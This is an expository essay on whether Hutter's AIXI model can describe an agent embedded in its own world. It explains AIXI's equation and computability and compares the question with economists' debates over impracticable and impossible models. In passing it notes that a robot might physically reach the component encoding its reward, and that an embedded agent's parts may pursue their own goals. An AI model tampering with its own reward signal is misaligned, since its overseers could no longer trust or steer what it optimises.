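# Can AIXI and other idealised rational-agent models describe an agent that is part of its own world?

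## What AIXI is and what makes an agent embedded

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and acts on it to maximise its expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a formal ideal of general intelligence. AIXI acts on its environment from outside, whereas every real agent is a small part of the world it acts on. This difference raises the question of whether AIXI is a standard that real agents meet only to some degree, or a description that no agent inside a world could satisfy. In their criticism of the rational agent of economics, Martin Hollis and Edward Nell called the first kind of model impracticable and the second impossible.

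The answer matters to current AI research because *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

### The cycle of actions and percepts

In each cycle, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess player might receive +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the next percept, or probabilities of percepts, for each history and each action that might follow it.

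In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes the agent's percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot read or alter, so the agent and environment interact only through the two shared tapes.

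If the agent knew which program the environment was running and had a fixed number of cycles to live, it would have only finitely many ways to behave. It could in principle try each one against the program and keep the one with the highest total reward. Hutter remarks that assuming a fully known environment makes the whole problem trivial. He proposed AIXI for the case where the agent does not know the program and so has to consider every possible program.

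### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. In cycle $k$, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl(r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. It is easiest to read from the right.

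Here $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. Given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, $q$ produces a sequence of percepts. The innermost sum includes only programs whose percepts match everything the agent has received so far and then continue with one particular imagined future. A program that gets a single past percept wrong is permanently excluded, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs this way. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

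Each surviving program counts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. That is the chance that $\ell(q)$ tosses of a fair coin would spell out the program. One more bit halves the weight, so a program of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who used it in the 1960s for pure prediction, with no actions involved. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence $x$ is

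$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|},$$

the probability that a universal machine running random bits as its program prints something that starts with $x$. No hypothesis that fits the data has zero weight, and simple hypotheses have more weight than complicated ones. The innermost sum in AIXI is the same quantity with actions added as inputs, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out. The surviving weights do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total would rescale the score of every action equally, and the ranking of the actions would not change.

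The sum $r_k + \cdots + r_m$, to the left of the weights, is the reward that the agent would collect in the imagined future. Multiplying this reward by the weight of that future, and adding the results for all futures, gives an expected reward.

The alternating maxima and sums represent planning. Each maximum picks the best action, and each sum averages over the percepts that could follow, since the agent does not control them. They alternate because the agent sees each percept before it has to choose its next action. One would work backwards, finding the best last action for every history that could lead up to it, then the best action before that, and so on to the present. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent's strongest reply where AIXI takes an average.

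Finally, $m$ is the horizon, the last cycle whose reward counts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, also treat agents that never stop, using a discount function that shrinks later rewards fast enough to keep their total finite. Genewein and colleagues note that there is no single correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones, so someone has to choose the horizon or discount.

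### A toy case

Suppose only two environments are possible. Environment A has a 2-bit program and environment B has a 3-bit program. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3. The agent has one cycle left and two actions. Action L gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Action R gives a reward of 0 in A and 1.5 in B.

| | A (weight 2/3) | B (weight 1/3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
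| Action L | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Action R | 0 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The agent takes L because A is the simpler hypothesis, even though R has the larger prize. If the agent then receives an observation that A's program could not have produced, A is ruled out and B gets all the weight. R is then worth 1.5 and L is worth 0.

A small change to the example shows what the alternation of maxima and sums adds. Suppose L and R each end the flow of rewards, so the agent can use only one of them, and add a third action, Look, which gives no reward but shows the agent which environment it is in. With one cycle left, Look has no value. With two cycles left, the agent can look and then take L in A or R in B, for an expected reward of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1.5, or about 1.17, compared with 0.67 from taking L at once. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could expect at most 0.67. AIXI explores only when what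 it could learn would raise its expected reward, so it needs no built-in preference for novelty.

### In what sense AIXI is the best

AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every environment. In the toy case, it does worse in B than an agent that always takes R. Genewein and colleagues claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with the weights above. Solomonoff's predictor has a stronger guarantee for learning. According to Leike and Hutter, if the data come from a computable source and a predictor given the source in advance would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most $E$ errors plus a number of the order of $\sqrt{E}$.

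The claim that AIXI is optimal has a weakness unrelated to embeddedness. Program lengths depend on the universal machine $U$, and although any two such machines agree on lengths up to a constant, the constant can be large. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst case, a "dogmatic" prior, in which the choice of $U$ gives very high weight to an environment that gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. An AIXI with that prior keeps to the policy, provided the policy earns a tolerable reward, and never finds out that departing would have been harmless. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) concludes that measures of intelligence built on such priors are entirely subjective. This is a serious objection to calling AIXI *the* best agent, but it would apply equally to an agent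 outside its world, so it does not help to decide whether an agent inside a world could be AIXI.

### Computable, lower semicomputable, limit computable

The answer to that question depends partly on how AIXI compares with the environments it considers. Comparing them requires three terms from the theory of computation that classify functions by how closely a program can approximate their values.

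A function is computable if some program prints the correct value for any input and then stops. It is lower semicomputable if some program prints an endless series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the correct value. Each estimate is a lower bound on the correct value, but the user doesn't know how far below it the estimate is. A function is limit computable if the estimates approach the correct value but may move down as well as up. Leike and Hutter compare this to an "anytime algorithm". The user can stop the program at any time and take the current answer, which will be close to the correct value if the program has run for long enough, but the user can't tell whether it has.

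The classic example is the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program answers it correctly in every case, so the answer is not computable. The answer can be written as a score of 1 if the program stops and 0 if it never does. One can estimate this score by starting at 0, running the program, and switching to 1 if it stops. The estimate changes at most once, and only upwards, so the score is lower semicomputable. If the scores are reversed, the estimate starts at 1 and may drop to 0. The reversed score is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

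The Solomonoff prior is lower semicomputable by a similar procedure. The procedure runs all programs side by side, a few steps each in turn, and adds $2^{-|p|}$ to a tally whenever a program $p$ has printed the sequence $x$, so the tally only grows. Predictions are harder to compute because the probability that $x$ will continue with a further symbol is a ratio of two such tallies, which can rise or fall as both grow. Leike and Hutter accordingly classify Solomonoff's predictions as limit computable, but not in any lower class.

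AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives some weight, consists of the lower semicomputable environments. Writers often call these "computable environments" for short. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in that class, and much of the criticism of the model stems from this mismatch.

### Alexei and Emmy

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the criticism its best-known form in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given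 game would respond to a given series of presses. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. For the purposes of play, he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

Unlike Alexei, who can poke the universe and see what happens, Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect. She "is the universe poking itself", as Demski and Garrabrant put it. She has no function to feed inputs into, and the action she will choose is itself a fact about her environment. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the others. Her head is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, let alone every possible one. She can also change herself, for better or worse. She is made of parts, and some of them may come to pursue their own goals.

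AIXI describes an agent like Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in fixed ways. Meulemans and colleagues call them decoupled. Hutter, who devised AIXI, accepts the description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and make the same comparison with a video game.

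An embedded agent is one like Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant give it four marks:

- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- it consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

They warn against treating these as four separate conditions. An agent can improve itself because it has parts. An environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is, since the same decision comes out in several places.

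Hutter's earlier papers also describe AIXI as an agent embedded in an unknown environment, but by "embedded" he means only that the agent and environment are two machines connected by their tapes. In his 2012 overview, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, which sees through a camera, moves its limbs with motors and earns part of its reward from the state of its battery. The robot has a body in the world, but none of the programs its brain considers as models of the world contains that brain. The robot is therefore still like Alexei, and not embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense.

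Several authors have tried to define precisely what it means for an agent to be part of its environment. Meulemans and colleagues define a "universe" as a single probability distribution over the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. Their agent has beliefs about universes, and therefore about its own actions as well as what it will see. This removes the separation between beliefs about the self and beliefs about the world, but it still divides events into actions and percepts, so it keeps the channels between agent and environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts with the environment, a computation that can run any algorithm, and makes the agent one of the algorithms it runs. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in 2012, defining the agent as just a collection of bits on the environment's own tape.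 Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful for understanding intelligence. The more completely a definition makes the agent part of the world, the less it seems to keep of the structure that let Hutter define the best action.

### What AIXI assumes

Genewein and colleagues list three core assumptions of AIXI: the environment is computable, the prior is Solomonoff's, and somebody has specified a horizon or discount. Emmy's situation shows that AIXI also makes other assumptions. Most of these are part of the set-up of two machines and two tapes and are not stated in the equation.

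- The channels are fixed. The possible actions and percepts stay the same from the first cycle to the last, and agent and environment influence each other in no other way.
- Every action has a definite consequence, whether or not the agent takes it. Each program $q$ returns percepts for any series of actions whatever, so AIXI can compare two actions by feeding both into the same function. Emmy has no such function.
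- The true environment is in the hypothesis class. The usual name for this is realizability. Leike and Hutter say that Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically work well only if it holds, and they consider it a weak assumption because the class is so large. For an agent smaller than its world it looks a good deal stronger.
- Thinking costs nothing. Hutter assumed unlimited computing resources in 2003, and AIXI also has a perfect memory of its whole history. However long the calculation takes, the environment waits for the next action.
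- AIXI is not among the things that it reasons about. Its hypotheses are lower semicomputable and its policy is not, so no hypothesis contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues draw the consequence that AIXI cannot consider itself part of its environment, and cannot consider another AIXI there either.
- The policy survives whatever happens. Experience changes which actions AIXI takes, but as Wyeth and Hutter observe, no event in the environment overwrites the rule by which it chooses them. An agent built from the same material as its surroundings has no private work tape to keep that rule safe.
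- Reward comes from outside, as a number on the input tape, and AIXI takes it at face value. In a robot the same number would be the state of some physical component, which the robot's own limbs might be able to reach.

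## Models that are impracticable and models that are impossible

Economists used an ideal agent, a consumer or firm that always picks the best option open to it, long before AI researchers did. The philosopher Martin Hollis and the economist Edward Nell attacked this model in *Rational Economic Man* (1975).

### What Hollis and Nell objected to

They criticised the textbook combination of neoclassical economics and positivism. Neoclassical economics explains prices and output by supposing that consumers and firms each maximise something, such as satisfaction or profit. Positivism is a philosophy of science which holds that only experience can justify claims about the world, and that theories should be judged by their predictions. Combining the two gave economists an answer to the complaint that people are not like the agents in the models. Milton Friedman's version of this answer, published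 in 1953, was that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the predictions are correct.

Hollis and Nell replied that economists do not really judge models by their predictions. Lavoie (1977) sets out their reasoning in *From Hollis and Nell to Hollis and Mises*. A failed prediction counts against a model only if the model applied to the case, and economic models apply only *ceteris paribus*, with other things equal. If a model predicts that people will buy less coffee when the price rises, and they buy more, the reason may be that their incomes rose too. According to Hollis and Nell, economists can check whether other things were equal only by measuring how badly the facts fit the model, so they can explain away any failed prediction by saying that other things were not equal. This seems too strong as a claim about all of economics, since statisticians can measure incomes separately. It is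 more convincing when the disturbing factor is something like a change of taste, which shows up only in what people buy.

An optimising model identifies the best choice for given resources and constraints. For example, a firm does best at the output where marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) equals marginal revenue (the income from selling one more unit). Economists turned this into a prediction that a rational firm will produce that amount. On Lavoie's account, Hollis and Nell found the prediction useless because people are not perfectly rational and typically don't know all their resources and constraints. The models can advise someone who wants to choose well, but they fail to describe or predict what people do.

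Hollis and Nell concluded that economics should be a deductive science like geometry. Lavoie was a partisan reader, since he was arguing for the rival deductive approach of Ludwig von Mises and the Austrian school. He praised the seven chapters of criticism and rejected the two in which Nell proposed his own starting point. Hooker's *Discussion Review* (1979) reviewed the book in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. *Re-reading Hollis and Nell* (2013) became the opening chapter of a book that Nell co-wrote on econometrics, the statistical side of economics. Ross's *The Economic Agent* (2012) defends the economic agent that Hollis and Nell attacked, and treats their book as the forerunner of many later attacks.

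### The two definitions

Lavoie uses one word, "unrealizable", for a range of economic models that runs from perfect competition to the Arrow-Debreu equilibrium, in which every market in an economy balances at once. That word can cover two different faults:

- A model is **impracticable** if nothing fits it in practice, for want of resources, although its assumptions are consistent and real things can approach them by degrees.
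- A model is **impossible** if nothing of the kind that its users want it to describe could fit it, because its assumptions conflict with one another or with being that kind of thing.

These definitions are a reconstruction of the distinction, not Hollis and Nell's own wording. They show why the distinction mattered in the argument over *ceteris paribus*. If rational economic man is impracticable, the economist's excuse can be fair, since better information and more time to think would bring behaviour closer to the model, but no improvement in conditions would do so if he is impossible.

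*Models, Fictions, and Conditionals* (2020) describes how scientists treat the properties of things as variables, whose possible values include some that nothing has ever had, and state laws that relate the variables across all of those values. An ideal is then one point in a space of possibilities, and we can ask how near a real thing is to it. Where no such variable exists, it may be meaningless to say that a real thing approaches the ideal by degrees.

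The phrase "being that kind of thing" is harder to define. Nell defined a thing's essence as the properties without which it could not be the thing it is, and he identified these with what it must have to go on existing. Lavoie objected that the two differ. A car's essential attributes make it a car, whereas maintenance and a driver who avoids collisions only keep it one. Lavoie seems right, and the same distinction applies to agents. Being part of the environment belongs to the definition of an embedded agent, while a charged battery is only a condition of its survival. A model that omits the battery is therefore only incomplete, but one that requires the agent not to be part of its environment contradicts the definition of what it is supposed to describe.

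### Trying the definitions on simple cases

A block sliding down a 30-degree slope accelerates at $g(\sin 30^\circ - \mu \cos 30^\circ)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. The acceleration is 4.06 metres per second squared when $\mu = 0.1$, 4.82 when $\mu = 0.01$, and 4.91 on a frictionless plane. The frictionless plane is an impracticable model. Polishing never brings friction to zero, but more polishing brings it closer, and the model's error shrinks in proportion.

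A model is not impossible in the sense defined above merely because the object it describes is physically impossible. Rappaport (1986), in *The Modal View and Defending Microeconomics*, classes frictionless surfaces and point masses as "ideal objects", which could not exist if accepted theory is right. But we can use the same theory to work out how much difference a little friction makes, so the frictionless plane remains a reliable guide to planes with a little friction.

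Treating a planet as a point mass, which has mass but no size, works well for calculating its path around the sun because the planet is small compared with its distance from the sun. The smaller this ratio, the smaller the error. But the same model cannot be used to calculate the length of the planet's day, because a point has no surface to turn towards the sun and away again. Making the planet smaller does not solve this problem. The same assumption can therefore be a good approximation for one purpose and useless for another, so we have to judge a model by the question we want to use it to answer.

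A chess player who searches the whole game tree, meaning every legal continuation to the end of the game, is a very clear case of an impracticable model. If each position offers 30 moves and a game lasts 80 turns, there are about $10^{118}$ continuations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine will examine them one by one. But the game is finite, the search is an ordinary computation, and a player can approach it by looking further ahead, which generally improves play.

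In the last case, a surveyor publishes a map in January that shows what will stand on every plot in a town in December. The builders read it, and on one plot they build a house if the map shows the plot empty and leave it empty if the map shows a house. The map is therefore wrong about that plot whatever it shows. Better predictions of what builders would do without seeing the map would not fix this. A complete and accurate published map of this town is an impossible model, although a map that the builders never saw could be complete and accurate.

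It is sometimes possible to predict accurately what people will do even if they read the prediction. Suppose a newspaper forecasts what percentage of drivers will use a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. If a forecast of $x$ per cent leads $100 - x$ per cent of them to use it, a forecast of 50 comes true. Whenever the response varies smoothly with the forecast, at least one accurate forecast exists. The map fails because the surveyor has only two possible entries and the builders make either one false.

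### Price-taking firms and a falling demand curve

Textbook economics offers a case in which it is less obvious which label fits. In the model of perfect competition, each firm is a price-taker: it accepts the market price and cannot change it by producing more or less. The model also assumes that the market demand curve falls, so that buyers will take a larger total quantity only at a lower price. Kapeller and Pühringer (2010), in *The internal consistency of perfect competition*, discuss a short proof that these assumptions cannot both hold. Let $P$ be the price, $q_i$ the output of firm $i$ and $Q$ the total output. Price-taking means that $\partial P/\partial q_i = 0$, and a falling demand curve means that $\partial P/\partial Q < 0$. If the firms act independently, one more unit from firm $i$ is one more unit in total, so $\partial Q/\partial q_i = 1$. Then

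$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial q_i} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial Q}\cdot\frac{\partial Q}{\partial q_i} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial Q} < 0,$$

and the firm moves the price after all. The economist George Stigler published this result in 1957, and Steve Keen built a wider attack on the theory of the firm around it from 2000. Kapeller and Pühringer say outright that such a model is an "impossible" one.

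Economists usually answer that each firm's influence on the price is real but negligible when there are many firms. Stigler showed that if $n$ equal firms share a market, one firm's marginal revenue is $P + P/(nE)$, where $P$ is the price and $E$ is the elasticity of demand, a negative number that measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With 100 firms and an elasticity of −1, marginal revenue is 99 per cent of the price, so treating the two as equal is an error of one per cent. The error shrinks as firms are added.

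Economists often support this with Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, in which each firm allows for its own effect on the price and takes the other firms' output as given. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 20 to make. Perfect competition would give a price of 20. The table compares Cournot's result with that of a different rule, which Keen claims fully rational firms would follow.

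| Number of firms | Price in the Cournot model | Price under Keen's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 28 | 60 |
| 99 | 20.8 | 60 |
| 999 | 20.08 | 60 |

If Keen is right, the price stays at the monopoly level however many firms there are, and perfect competition approximates nothing. Kapeller and Pühringer could find no mathematical error in his proof and accept this consequence, but a numerical example suggests that they should not. With nine firms under Keen's rule, each sells about 4.4 units at a price of 60. A firm that broke the rule by making one more unit would sell it for 59, at a cost of 20, and would lose about 4.4 on its other sales because the price had dropped by 1. Its profit would rise by about 35. The model assumes that firms maximise their own profits independently, and firms that pass up such gains are not doing that. Keen and Russell Standish ran simulations in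 which the firms settled near Keen's result, but they called the outcome "emergent effective collusion".

Another reply replaces the separate firms with a continuum of firms, as numerous as the points on a line and each without size. Kapeller and Pühringer object that infinitely many zeros still add up to zero output. This is a poor objection, since a line has length even though its points have none. Their stronger objection is that this is a different model from the one in the textbooks.

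The assumptions of perfect competition therefore contradict one another for any finite number of firms, yet consistent models can come as close as one likes to its conclusions. Kapeller and Pühringer compare it with Isaac Newton's first model of a planetary system, in which a point-like planet circles a sun that cannot move. Under Newton's third law the planet must pull on the sun, so the assumptions conflict, and they argue that Newton could not accept this model even as an approximation. Newton did replace it, but treating the sun as fixed changes Jupiter's calculated period of nearly twelve years by only about two days, because Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass. The error is smaller for lighter planets. A contradiction between a model's assumptions is always a fault, but some contradictions have less effect as one moves towards the ideal, which is not true of the contradiction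 in the published map.

Kapeller and Pühringer are more persuasive when they demand a way to measure the error. Physicists know how far a real gas departs from an ideal one because the virial equations add correction terms to the ideal gas law. Kapeller and Pühringer find nothing comparable in economics. Cournot's model is itself an idealisation, other models of a few large firms do not all converge on perfect competition, and the argument rarely uses observed prices. They quote the philosopher Carl Hempel, who complained in 1965 that economics had no broader theory from which its idealisations followed as special cases. Without such a theory, it means little to claim that a model is approximately right.

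They also ask who sets the price if every firm accepts it. Economists have sometimes imagined an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply equals demand. Price-taking is an approximation when used to work out how much a firm will produce at a given price, and it improves as firms are added. But it can't explain even approximately how the price comes about, because it leaves out everyone who could set one.

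### How strong a claim "impossible" makes

Something is logically impossible if no consistent world contains it, computationally impossible if no world whose agents are limited to ordinary computation contains it, and physically impossible if the physics of our own world rules it out. Logical impossibility is the strongest claim and implies the other two. Computational impossibility implies physical impossibility only if nothing in our physics can compute more than a Turing machine can, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

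| Example | Logically possible? | Possible with ordinary computation? | Possible in our world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess player who searches the whole tree | Yes | Yes | No |
| A device that tells, for every ordinary program, whether it ever stops | Yes | No | No, as far as anyone knows |
| An accurate published map for builders who always reverse it | No | No | No |

No program can do the job of the device in the middle row. Mathematicians call such devices oracles and reason about them without contradiction, provided that the programs the device evaluates have no access to it. A program with access could be written to get the device's answer about itself and then do the opposite, as the builders do with the map.

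The claim that AIXI cannot describe any possible embedded agent requires logical impossibility, because "any possible" covers every consistent world, including worlds with oracles and worlds far larger than ours. A single consistent world containing an embedded agent that fits AIXI's description would refute the claim. Showing that AIXI is uncomputable, or that it would not fit into our universe, is therefore not enough. These weaker results also do not settle whether a model is impracticable or impossible, since physics forbids a frictionless plane and yet the plane is a perfectly good limiting case.

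Only AIXI's mathematics can show whether it has to be larger than its environment or just happens to be larger in every existing construction. Demski and Garrabrant write that dualistic models require the agent to be larger than its environment, and they describe an embedded agent as smaller than its environment. If both statements are definitions, it follows immediately that a dualistic model cannot describe an embedded agent, but not that AIXI has to be larger than its environment.

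Intuition is not much help either. Morgan (2025), in *Alternative worlds*, observes that the criteria for separating possible worlds from impossible ones remain unclear, although scientists routinely have to make such judgements. A world with an oracle is strange, but that does not make it contradictory. Anyone who claims that a model is logically impossible has to show that its assumptions conflict, as the proof about price-taking firms does.

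### Two defences of models that nobody fits

Ross thinks that critics such as Hollis and Nell misunderstand the purpose of the economic agent. He argues that economists built it up as part of a family of models, unlike people, whom we find in the world. Over time, he says, it lost its human features. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons had in mind a creature with sensations, or at least the side of a person concerned with material wants. By the 1940s Paul Samuelson was deriving preferences from observable market demand and said he had no professional interest in the psychology behind them. On Ross's account, the agent is now a reference point to which an economist attaches a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options.

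The agent's preferences must cover all the options and be transitive, so an agent who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water also prefers coffee to water. The agent need not be one human being with a body and a memory. Ross compares the agent with income. People see their salaries, but income, in the technical sense, is the most that someone could have spent in a year without ending it poorer. Nobody asks economists to give up this concept because it doesn't appear on payslips, or physicists to stop modelling fields and go back to generalising about rocks and tables.

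This is a good answer to the complaint that people are not like economic agents. It changes the model's subject from persons to systems of production and exchange, though Ross accepts that economists may still have to justify the concept by how it serves their own goals. A defender of AIXI could similarly say that Hutter never offered it as a description of a robot. But if AIXI does not describe agents in a world, we cannot infer directly from its optimality how such agents should behave, and its usefulness to people who study them needs a separate argument.

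Rappaport offers another defence of economic models, that they describe possibilities. He is answering what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the simple criticism, that nobody can rationally accept microeconomics because it is full of falsehoods. In Rappaport's view, a theoretical model contains truths about hypothetical entities, which would exist if certain conditions held. He can truly describe a forest fire that would break out in the Santa Cruz Mountains under certain conditions, although no fire is burning there. Similarly, "Consumers' preferences are transitive" is true of the hypothetical consumers in the model. It becomes a claim about real people, and may turn out false, only when an economist applies the model to a particular case, such as the petrol buyers of Santa Cruz County. Many failed applications would be a reason to lose interest in the model, but they would not make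 it false.

The economist Robert Sugden similarly holds that models describe counterfactual worlds the modeller has built, not simplified pictures of the real one. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of racial segregation. Sugden thinks that only inductive inference can justify applying a conclusion about such a world to ours, and that the inference is stronger when the model is a credible account of what could have been true.

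Both views can justify a model that is impracticable, but not one that is logically impossible. The map and its builders could not exist together under any conditions, so nothing is true of them as hypothetical entities in the way that something is true of the fire. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model with contradictory assumptions supports any conclusion and its opposite. Sugden's requirement is stricter than consistency, because a consistent world can be too unlike ours for us to learn anything from its behaviour. Anyone who says that AIXI describes a possibility therefore has to say which one. A world in which AIXI acts on its environment from outside, like someone playing a video game, can be consistent, but it doesn't contain an embedded agent.

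### The test by degrees

These cases suggest a way to test each assumption of an ideal model, which is to relax it gradually towards the condition of real agents and see whether the model's conclusions also change gradually. If they do, the assumption is at worst impracticable. But if the original question loses its meaning, as the length of the day does for a point, or has no correct answer, as with the published map, the problem itself has changed in kind.

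The test requires a variable that can be relaxed and a broader theory that covers both the ideal case and the cases near it. For the frictionless plane, that theory is the equation that includes the coefficient of friction, $\mu$. The question must also stay fixed, because the verdict on the same economic model changes when the question shifts from how much firms produce to where prices come from.

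An idealised model can be possible even if its conclusions change suddenly when the agent's powers are limited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they know they will play 100 rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so both defect. Round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so both defect there as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that defection is the only equilibrium for players with unlimited powers of reasoning, which they find troubling. Game theorists have shown that players with too little memory to count the rounds can sustain cooperation. The model of the unlimited player is consistent, and scoring well means the same thing for both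 kinds of player, but the model is a bad guide to agents that fall short of it. So even when an ideal agent is possible, an agent with more computing power will not necessarily behave more like it.

When an assumption cannot be relaxed, the cause may also be the particular model rather than the ideal. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, question the common belief among philosophers that scientists can simply reverse an idealisation by putting back what they left out. The parts of a model may depend on one another so closely that nobody can change one alone. If AIXI's equation breaks down without an assumption, another equation might still serve the same purpose for an embedded agent. A failed relaxation is therefore a reason to look for a conflict between the assumption and being embedded, but only finding such a conflict would justify calling the ideal impossible for such an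 agent.

Researchers can relax some of AIXI's assumptions gradually, by reducing the computing power, the memory or the length of the programs considered. It is less clear what it would mean to relax the separation between agent and environment gradually.

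## Does AIXI fail only because it is too powerful and too large?

Hutter claimed in 2003 that he had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". If he was right, AIXI is impractical for the same reason as a chess player who searches the whole game tree. The mathematics of AIXI supports much of this view.

### How hard AIXI is to compute

Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that no program computes AIXI's policy, whichever universal machine sets the program lengths. They assume such a program exists and use it to build a hostile environment. The environment runs a copy of AIXI, gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what the copy does, and gives the maximum reward in every cycle after the agent first acts differently.

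This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight $w$ above zero. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, so its expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, would fall towards 0 and eventually below $w$. Departing from the policy would then have an expected reward of at least $w$, because the hostile environment gives a reward of 1 for it. AIXI would be choosing the worse action, which contradicts its definition, so the program cannot exist.

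Some uncomputable functions are harder to approximate than others. A program can approximate a limit computable function without help, but to approximate a function at the next level in the same way, it needs a halting oracle, a device that tells whether any ordinary program ever stops. The table gives the levels at which Leike and Hutter place AIXI and an agent that knows its environment from the start.

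| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |

Exact optimality is harder to compute because of ties. If two actions have the same expected reward, a program that keeps refining its estimates of both will never find out that they are equal, since a tiny difference might still appear. An agent that accepts any action within, say, 0.01 of the best does not have to determine whether they are equal. The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so Leike and Hutter do not consider it much of a restriction. They hold that an ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to guide practical research, and near-optimal AIXI meets this standard.

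It meets the standard only under a revised definition of expected reward. Hutter's original definition for an endless life counted rewards only in futures that go on forever, so an action that gave a reward of 1 and then ended the environment was worth less than one that gave almost no reward but kept the environment going. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts both rewards, which is more sensible and easier to compute. They state that exact AIXI is not limit computable. The lower bounds they list prove this for the original definition, on certain universal machines, but seem to leave it open for the revised one.

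Limit computability gives a weaker kind of approximation than the frictionless plane does. An engineer who knows the coefficient of friction can work out how far the plane's prediction is from the truth, but someone running an anytime algorithm for AIXI can't tell how far its current action is from optimal. On some universal machines, no program can even compute an upper bound on how long the algorithm will take to find a near-optimal action. If one could, the near-optimal policy would be computable, and Leike and Hutter prove that it is not.

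*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure is an agent's expected reward averaged over all the environments in AIXI's class, with AIXI's weights, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. To get close to that score, a computable agent needs only a table of what AIXI would do in the first $k$ cycles. After that it can do anything, because discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

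Suppose each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before and only two percepts are possible. An agent using a table that covers 44 cycles would score within 0.01 of AIXI, and the table would have about 18 trillion entries. Filling it in would require AIXI's own choices, which no general procedure can compute. But the table is finite, so a large enough machine could hold it.

### AIXItl

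Hutter constructed a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, where $t$ limits the computing time per cycle and $l$ limits the length of a program. He first considered keeping AIXI's equation and including only environments with short, fast programs, but the agent would still have to search every possible future. In chess, it would be guaranteed to play better than opponents who search by brute force for a reasonable time, but such opponents play very poorly.

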